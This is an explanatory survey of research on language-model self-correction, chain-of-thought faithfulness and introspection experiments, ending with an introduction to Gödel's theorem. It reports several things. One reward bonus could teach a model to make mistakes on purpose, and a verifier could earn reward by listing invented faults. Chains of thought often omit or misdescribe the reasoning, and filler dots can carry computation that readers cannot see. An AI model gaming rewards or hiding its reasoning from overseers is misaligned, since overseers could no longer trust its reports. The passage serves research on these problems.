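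The more accurate a model already is, the higher p/q must be for revision to help. With a = 0.95, p/q must exceed 19, so a model that corrects a fifth of its wrong answers can spoil only about 1% of its right ones before revision lowers its accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this requirement is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

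*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) predicts how accuracy changes as a model repeatedly revises its answer. Let p be the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and q the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. If p and q stay constant and each revision depends only on the latest answer, accuracy approaches p/(p + q), regardless of its starting value. With p = 0.20, the limit is 0.77 if q = 0.06 and 0.87 if q = 0.03. The theory treats each question separately, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy on a whole test, where some mistakes are much easier to correct than others.

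### Early gains that came from the answer key

In 2023, several researchers reported large gains from asking models to review their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A model that had already answered correctly was never asked to revise, so revision couldn't lower accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, a model could even reach the right answer by eliminating the others.

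Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the answer key:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with answer key | One unaided revision | Two unaided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

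GPT-3.5 did especially badly on the common-sense questions, probably because the wrong options often sounded relevant and being asked to review its answer made it more likely to switch to one of them. The wording of the request made some difference. GPT-4 Turbo's score on school maths fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one request and to 91.0% after another, but none of the three requests the researchers tried raised it.

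Some other gains came from poor instructions for the first attempt. In an earlier study, revision raised a model's score on a writing test from 44% to 67%, but the request for revision explained the task more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues gave the fuller explanation at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Revision also uses extra computing, so to be worthwhile it should do better than simply asking again. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems, accuracy was 83.0% after nine replies, compared with 88.2% from taking the most common of nine independent answers. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that nobody had yet shown successful self-correction on general tasks by prompting alone, but found good results where models had reliable outside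 feedback or a large amount of further training.

### Learning to leave right answers alone

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers without help. They tested it on 500 maths problems. Before training, its revisions corrected 23 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

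The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of successful corrections, but this helped little. One version learned to leave its first answer unchanged, so it scored 55.0% on both attempts. Another got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made as training changed it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem, because a model can get a high reward by giving its best answer at once and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. The first stage rewarded right answers at the second attempt and penalised any drift in the first attempts, so the model could improve only by revising. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus equal to the change in reward from the first attempt to the second, multiplied by a constant. If a right answer is worth 1 and the constant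 is 2, the bonus is 2 for correcting a wrong answer and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

In principle, this bonus could teach a model to make mistakes on purpose. A repaired mistake would earn 3 in total, while two right answers would earn only 2. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, because accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%, close to the 61.8% that the researchers got by training a model on single attempts.

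After training, the model's revisions corrected 29 wrong answers and made only 7 correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. One problem required finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model first gave 1, then recalculated the product and gave the right answer, 3.

In the formula, p rose from 10% to 14.5% and q fell from 30% to 2.3%. The model got somewhat better at repairing wrong answers, but it improved mainly by spoiling far fewer right ones. It had no answer key during the test, so it corrected its answers unaided, although its rewards in training had come from an answer key. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of revision.

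### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps in their chain of thought without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this helps. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and counted everything in the chain of thought after the model first reached an answer as reflection.

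More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

These figures may sound worse than they are, because a model that is usually right at the first attempt should usually confirm its answer. Accuracy also rose, which means that more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. GPT-4 couldn't achieve this in 2023. The method also leaves out every mistake that a model corrects before it reaches an answer. If a model drops a minus sign on line five and restores it on line eight, Kang and colleagues count the correction as part of the first attempt. Their results are good evidence that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but they don't measure how much a model gains by correcting itself along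 the way.

They also trained two smaller models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. Training on more reflection raised the accuracy of the models' first answers by an average of 3.75 points, but increased the benefit from their own later reflection by only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the extra reflection helped by showing the models several ways to solve the same problem.

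The results are less encouraging for open-ended work. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised scores, but models repeated the original kind of failure in 85% of 567 attempts. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models did. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned a rule against copying existing test questions and then chose an existing question anyway. Stating the rule evidently did not make the model check its answer against it.

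### Missing an error in one's own reply

A model can know enough to correct an error and still leave it uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message with the question or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. In Tsui's example, a model corrected the error in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

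Tsui defined the "blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of a model's accuracy after its own error to its accuracy after the user's error. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Those errors were planted. When Tsui attributed to the user real errors that models had made and missed, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. In most of the other cases, the model may not have known enough to correct the error, whether it appeared in the model's own answer or in a user's message. The two versions also differ in more than who made the error, because a user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has reached a natural place to stop. Tsui accepts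 that the experiment can't separate these explanations, and so doesn't claim that models recognise their own writing.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 rose from 57% to 90%, close to that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so these scores measure only p. A model that writes "Wait" after all its answers may also change some right answers to wrong ones, and we would need to know how many before recommending this.

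The likely cause is the text that models learn from. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in several training datasets. Typical examples for ordinary assistants had none, while those written by reasoning models had between 30 and 170. Training a small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though few of the examples were about maths. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot. The failure therefore seems to be largely learned from polished writing, and training can remove much of it.

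### A model that marks its own proofs

Checking a proof is harder than checking a sum, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model, the verifier, easily found flaws. They aimed to train the proof-writing model to check its work as strictly as the verifier did.

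The researchers trained the verifier first. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians'. But it could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right grade while listing faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults were real. When they included its judgments in the reward, the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself assigned those scores, so they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

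The model that writes the proofs then had to follow each one with an assessment of its own. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. That score depended on whether the model gave itself the right grade and whether the faults it reported were real. If the assessment has no other defects, the rewards work out like this:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's grade for itself | Reward |
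|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model with a bad proof does better by admitting it than by claiming success, and better still by repairing the proof before it finishes. As the proofs improved, the researchers used difficult new ones to retrain the verifier. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the researchers counted a fault only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human graders.

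For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify real faults in its own proof.

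This is strong evidence that a model can find and repair errors in its own reasoning without outside help while it works. A program organised the 64 proofs and their checks, but a single model did all the writing and checking. The number of checks suggests that a single check is still unreliable. People also supplied a great deal beforehand, including the grades for the first proofs and the definition of a good proof.

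### When the answer and the check disagree

Agolli argues that a system can do worse by withdrawing every answer its own check rejects, even if the check is usually right. In a hypothetical example, a reliable critic has questioned 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. The system keeps those that have a certain internal signal, which is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. If each sound conclusion it keeps counts as 1 and each unsound one as −1, the system scores 50, whereas withdrawing everything would score 0.

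The system also has a self-assessment that can't use this signal but has some other information. It judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. But it rejects 101 conclusions that the system keeps, and 57 of these are sound, so giving it a veto would lower the score from 50 to 37. The reason is similar to the one behind the revision formula. A check that is right 92% of the time overall can be wrong in most of the cases where it would change the outcome.

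Agolli recommends checking further when a model's answer and self-assessment disagree, since the self-assessment still identifies the conclusions that most need checking. The example depends on chosen numbers, and Agolli says no study has yet measured this kind of signal for sound reasoning. But the example does give a reason against training a model simply to make its answers and self-assessments agree, because the model could do so by approving whatever it had already decided.

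### Correcting the check itself

A check can also be faulty in a way that a model won't discover by applying it more carefully. Suppose a model has to solve √(x + 2) = x. It squares both sides to get x + 2 = x², which has the solutions 2 and −1. If it checks these answers against the squared equation, both pass. But −1 doesn't solve the original equation, because √1 is 1, not −1. To correct this mistake, the model has to notice that its check is faulty and instead substitute each answer into the original equation.

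The training experiments weren't designed to test whether a model can revise a standard in this way. Kumar and colleagues' model learned to match an answer key. Shao and colleagues came closer, because their verifier learned partly from grades that the system had produced itself, and so became better at applying its standard to difficult proofs. But the developers wrote the grading rules, and the system couldn't change them.

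Models can criticise their own standards in words. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to identify writing by a teenager, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. For example, it acknowledged that it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of youth. Yet it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident. This shows that a fluent diagnosis is poor evidence of good judgment, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. The study didn't test whether DeepSeek V4 could learn from its explanations, because every session started afresh and gave it no chance to apply them.

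The researchers suggest giving a model a new case in the same conversation after it has explained its mistake. To test whether it has corrected its standard of correctness, an experimenter could have the model check its solutions against the squared equation, show it that −1 fails in the original, and then give it new kinds of problems in which a similar shortcut would lead it to accept wrong answers. A model that had corrected only its answer would keep trusting such shortcuts. The experimenter should also object to a good test without giving a valid reason, to check that the model doesn't change its standards just to please the user.

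## Do models' accounts of their own thinking match what they compute?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but the model had used a different method. A model that misdescribes its reasoning will have difficulty criticising it. The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers may also misdescribe its reasoning, because training usually rewards the model for right answers, not for an accurate record of how it reached them.

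A chain of thought may have no effect on the answer, like working that a student adds after copying a neighbour's answer. It may also affect the answer but omit other things that influenced it. Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours one option. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete account would mention it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) note in *Reading Between the Dots* that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had relied on was often below 20% in some tests, though much higher in others.

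### Altering one step at a time

Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing the step and seeing what the model does next. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with 11 models, mostly on maths problems. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer straight away, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed.

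A step can seem unimportant just because earlier steps contain the same information. The researchers therefore tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model has written "7 × 8 = 56" and the researchers change 56 to 59. The model's confidence in its original answer falls from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 20% when they are altered too. The average drop is 6 percentage points, so the step scores 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point.

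By this standard, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on one set of maths problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Even some steps in which a model appeared to check its work made almost no difference. The model did nearly as well when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and asked it to answer from the rest, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

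The score probably underrates steps that prepare for later ones. Early in a long solution, a model that has to answer at once will often be wrong whether or not the latest step is intact, so changing a useful step has little effect on its confidence. This could partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. The deletion test has a similar weakness. The remaining steps may contain results that the model reached with the help of the deleted ones, so it may still find the conclusion without steps it originally needed.

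### Search records from the wrong maze

Reasoning steps written in ordinary language are hard to check, so some researchers use puzzles in which a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The work comes from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks reasoning models mostly perform approximate retrieval.

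The models learned to write a search record before giving the route. The records came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of f = g + h. g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h estimates the steps left by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A cell 4 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns and 2 rows away, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. A program marked a record invalid if it contained any illegal operation, such as exploring a wall.

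One model, trained on mazes without loops, wrote a record of its search before giving a route. It found a valid route in 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and the search record was also valid in 97.7% of these successes. A model trained only on the routes solved 10.0%, so writing something first helped.

The researchers then shuffled the records in the training data, so that each maze came with a correct route but a search record from some other maze. The models trained on these data never wrote a valid record for the maze in front of them, but they usually did at least as well:

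| Mazes used in training | Mazes used in the test | Trained on the right records | Trained on records from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning widened the gap between right answers and right records when the researchers rewarded the model in the third row for valid routes. When they had trained it on the right records, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its successes with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This result fits the view of Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic, who told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful chains of thought.

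For the maze result, the researchers trained separate models, one on relevant records and another on irrelevant ones. People sometimes describe the result as if the researchers had instead replaced a working model's reasoning with nonsense and it had carried on unaffected. The experiment shows that text can help a model without being about the problem, but not that the model trained on relevant records ignored them. To test that, the researchers would have to alter a record while the model was writing it. The models also had only about 380 million parameters, although the researchers report broadly similar results from further training of a language model with 8 billion.

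In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop calling such text "thinking", because the name suggests that it shows users the model's reasoning. The maze results are a good reason not to assume that it does. But a chain of thought can be accurate, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular one is informative.

### Dots in place of words

Irrelevant text may help a model by letting it do more computation before it answers. Each extra token passes through all the network's layers, and the results can influence later tokens even if the extra token is meaningless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested the extreme case, in which a model produces only a row of dots before its answer.

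One of their tasks was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts. For example, in a list of the digit pairs 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three work because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A model can solve this by adding every pair of items and then looking for a third item that cancels the result. The sums don't depend on one another, so the network can work out one at each dot.

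A small model with 34 million parameters solved this task perfectly when it had dots and failed when it had to answer immediately. But it learned to use the dots only because the researchers also trained it on written solutions that split the problem into these independent sums. It didn't learn to use the dots from solutions in which each step depended on earlier results, as steps in people's reasoning often do. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots.

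Later and larger models do gain from filler tokens without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when at least 100 dots, numbers or letters came between the question and the answer. On short systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. Dots before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had no question to work on yet.

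To look for the calculation, the researchers then applied the network's last step to the activations at each dot. This step normally turns the final layer's activations into scores for tokens, so applying it to earlier layers indicates which token scores highest partway through the calculation. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

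To check whether the model used this hidden work, they copied the stored activity at the dots from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact. Copying raised the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th among the tokens that the model might produce, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore carried information about the particular question that affected the model's answer.

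A model can therefore do several steps of reasoning without writing any of them down. Anyone reading its output, including the model itself in a later conversation, would learn nothing about those steps from the dots. But researchers with access to the activations could recover the hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases by having another language model pick them out from lists of likely tokens.

### Problems that need the working

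These results are compatible with written steps mattering a great deal on some problems. The strongest argument that they do is that a long enough written chain of thought can carry out a long series of dependent steps, while adding dots can't, as Pfau and colleagues explain. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups many times. To know where the ball is after the tenth swap, you need to know where it was after the ninth. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many dependent steps before it has to produce a token. If it writes down the ball's position, the position goes back in as input and the next swap can start from it. A dot doesn't pass a result back in this way.

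If this argument is right, written steps should matter more on harder problems. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took a solution that had led to a right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 or insert a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. The model could follow the false step to a wrong answer, point out the error and recover, or reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

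Google's Gemma 2 9B followed the false step 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions, and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. Its normal accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the false steps misled it more often on the problems it found harder. This pattern also held within the exam, where the questions all had the same format. It followed false steps 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology but 53.7% in global facts.

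Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to difficulty and almost none to the type of false step, which seems too strong given their own figures. On multi-step arithmetic from the hardest set, changing a number misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, while the verbal changes misled it at most about 24% of the time. Difficulty does seem to matter for each type of change, since the corresponding figures for school maths were only 3.9% and 6.5%.

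A model may follow a false step on a hard problem because it needs the written result to continue, or because its own answer is uncertain and it adopts whatever is written. A false number in a long calculation probably tests the first explanation, while "the answer is clearly B" mostly tests the second. A model that recovers from a false step may have ignored the text or read it carefully enough to reject it. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model in the study, followed fewer false steps, possibly because it had learned to check them.

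In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied chains of thought without planting errors in them. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at various points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe on the activations, making the model answer immediately, and asking another language model whether the text so far had settled on an answer. On multiple-choice questions that mainly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began close to chance and improved as the written reasoning went on.

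The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference in how quickly accuracy rose for the probe and for the model reading the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text was a less complete guide than DeepSeek-R1's, even on the harder science questions. Cutting off the chain of thought once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

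Boppana and colleagues call the early mismatch "performative" reasoning. The term suggests pretence, but we wouldn't usually say a person was pretending if they thought of an answer at once and still went through the options before committing to it. The study also found that the model seemed to change its mind almost only in replies where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. An "aha" in the text is therefore some evidence of a real internal change, even though Zhao and colleagues found that particular checking steps can have no effect.

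When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working on the systems of equations, each intermediate value became readable in its activations just before the model wrote it, so the text matched the calculation well. This evidence comes from one kind of simple problem, and the model was given examples that showed how to lay out its steps. Most users can't make such comparisons, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models.

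### When a true report isn't introspection

A model's correct answer to a question about itself may be only weak evidence of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer. The model could have learned this in training, without examining its own network, just as people know they have a liver without having seen it.

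Lindsey requires a model's report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that the model would have said something different if the state had been different. The state must also influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already written. A model that concludes it is preoccupied with bread because it has mentioned bread in every sentence doesn't meet this requirement, since anyone reading the conversation could conclude the same. Finally, the model must have registered the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate the activity for "love" and ask what the model is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word has become more likely.

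Some researchers look for this kind of self-knowledge by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with equal information about it did, which is good evidence that it had some information about itself that the other model lacked. According to Gangloff, this worked only on simple tasks like those in training. Singh and colleagues also point out that the model could have worked out what it would do by running the same calculation, without representing that calculation. Similarly, a person can predict how they would finish a familiar tune by humming it, without knowing how their memory works.

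In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights, and the models could then report the weights accurately. For example, a model might have learned to care twice as much about a flat's price as about its size. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed them from what people usually prefer. But it could have learned a fact about its preferences during training and recalled it, instead of observing how it made each choice.

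In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. A model's reports about itself show introspection only if they are more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same computing or less. Song and colleagues found that some apparent successes don't meet this standard. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team had sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to the activity each sentence produced in a model. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the group for new sentences.

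The model could have predicted these groups from the sentences, without reading its own activations, because the groups largely matched whether the action was morally wrong. When Singh and colleagues used the activations to derive new groups that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common group.

### Planting a concept in the activations

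Lindsey's own experiment avoids this problem, because the text contains no clue to the right answer. To plant the concept "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for many other words, which left a pattern specific to bread. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations while it read the question and answered it.

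A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before the concept's name appeared in its reply, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the commercial models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. With that many trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below 20%.

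Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose right answer was "no", and Opus 4.1 didn't say "yes" any more often. When he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected thoughts at almost the same rate, 18%. This makes it less likely that the model was claiming to detect a thought just to mention the planted word.

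Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the model's answer, but the model did not recognise the injection. When the injection was too strong, the model often fixated on the concept or wrote nonsense. Lindsey also warns that the experiment supports only the model's report of an injected thought and its name for the concept. The model may be making up other details, such as that the thought feels "intrusive" or "vivid".

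Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can judge its own work. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intentional if the researchers had also planted the concept in its activations before the word appeared. This suggests that its answer drew on its earlier activity as well as the text. It also shows that researchers could easily mislead the model, which had not chosen the word in either case.

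### Noticing that something is unusual

Researchers have since repeated the injection experiment with models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports results for 821 concepts in a Qwen model and a Llama model. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Claude's rate was lower, but it counted only trials in which Claude also named the concept. Qwen and Llama often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

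In smaller models, even the detection may not be real. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a test like Lindsey's that includes questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Injections raised the likelihood of "yes" on these questions as much as on the question about injected thoughts, so the whole effect was a general shift towards "yes". Lindsey's results for Opus 4.1 suggest that larger models may not have this problem. Gangloff also cites work by Hahami and colleagues (2025) in which models could sometimes tell which of several sentences researchers had interfered with, though only when the injections were in the early layers. A general shift towards "yes" can't explain this result.

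*Latent Introspection* (2026) deals with another weakness by switching the injection off before the model writes anything, so the injected pattern can't directly push the model towards particular words as it answers. The model can reveal the injection only through whatever effect the pattern had on the activity stored from earlier text.

Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials where someone had changed its activations. A model could therefore get every trial right by noticing that something was odd, without detecting any interference. Singh and colleagues added trials in which nobody changed the activations but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, often reported an injected thought on these trials too.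 When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart.

This is good evidence that these models' reports don't specifically track changes to their activations. It is weaker evidence that they can't monitor themselves, because a system could notice a strange thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept this point. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, and they think training could probably teach a model to separate the two cases.

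Training greatly improves detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The trained models correctly named 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in that training. But detection can be very reliable even if a system doesn't represent its own states. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity exceeds a certain level. To show that a model does more than this, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents its other states and show that the model uses it in its report.

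### People also get their reasons wrong

People can confidently give causes for their behaviour that weren't the real ones, which psychologists call confabulation. The standard reference is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review. For example, a shopper might say that she chose a jacket for its cut when she would have chosen whichever jacket hung at the front. Her explanation is a plausible guess about why someone would choose that jacket, not a lie. Singh and colleagues add that people's sense of how well they have memorised something can come from its familiarity rather than from access to the memory.

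Claude's explanation of its addition looks similar to the mistakes people make when explaining their own thinking, since it gave the usual reason for a right answer instead of describing how it got there. This similarity, like the reasoning mistakes that people and models share, is a reason not to hold models to a stricter standard than people, but it doesn't show that the errors have the same cause or are equally common.

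A model with poor introspection can still find mistakes in its work. For example, it can check that 36 + 59 is 95 by calculating 95 − 59, without knowing how it did the addition. Models that have succeeded at checking proofs likewise examined the written proof rather than the process that produced it. When a problem is long enough that the model has to write down intermediate results, the text also contains much of the reasoning that led to the answer, so the model can go back to a faulty line.

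Revising a standard is harder, because the model has to identify which standard it applied. Suppose a user suggests that the answer to a chemistry question is C, and the model picks C and defends it with a chemical argument. If it later learns that C is wrong, it may correct the chemistry but still give too much weight to what users say. None of the injection experiments tested whether a model that detects an unusual state can use that detection to correct a habit like this.

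But the model could detect the habit without introspection. It could answer the same question in separate sessions, with and without the user's remark, and compare the results. Psychologists discover the real causes of people's choices in much the same way, by changing one thing at a time. Someone would have to give the model the tools to run these tests, and the model would have to think of testing the remark's influence. It would also need to store the results for later conversations.

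## Does Gödel's theorem show that machines cannot understand themselves?

Experiments can show that a particular model misreports its own reasoning, but not that every possible machine must. Some philosophers have tried to draw a more general conclusion from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, any consistent set of rules that covers enough arithmetic leaves at least one truth unproved. People can apparently see that this truth holds, which suggests that a person is not a machine and that machines can't fully reflect on themselves.

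### A sentence about its own proof

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every provable statement. One axiom might be that x + 0 = x for every number x, and one rule might be that "A" and "if A, then B" let us derive "B". A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

Gödel first turned statements into numbers, so that a system for arithmetic could describe its own statements. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. The statement "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 2, 1, and we can store them as the exponents of the first three prime numbers: 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone who knows the codes can recover the statement from 90. A proof is a finite list of statements, so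 it gets a number too. A mechanical calculation can check whether one number encodes a proof of the statement encoded by another, and a system T with enough arithmetic can represent that calculation. T can therefore express "T does not prove statement number n".

The next step is to make such a statement refer to itself. Some formulas have a blank for a number, such as "__ is even". Let F be the formula "T does not prove the statement you get by taking formula number __ and putting its own number in its blank." Let f be F's number, and let G be the statement you get by putting f in F's blank. G is about the statement you get by taking formula number f, which is F, and putting f in its blank. That statement is G itself, so G means "T does not prove G".

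Suppose that T proves G. The proof is a finite list that T can check, so T also proves "T proves G". But G means that T does not prove G, so T has proved a contradiction. If T is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove G, which makes G true. This is the first incompleteness theorem. If T is sound, it can't disprove G either, because that would mean proving something false.

The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

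### Lucas's argument

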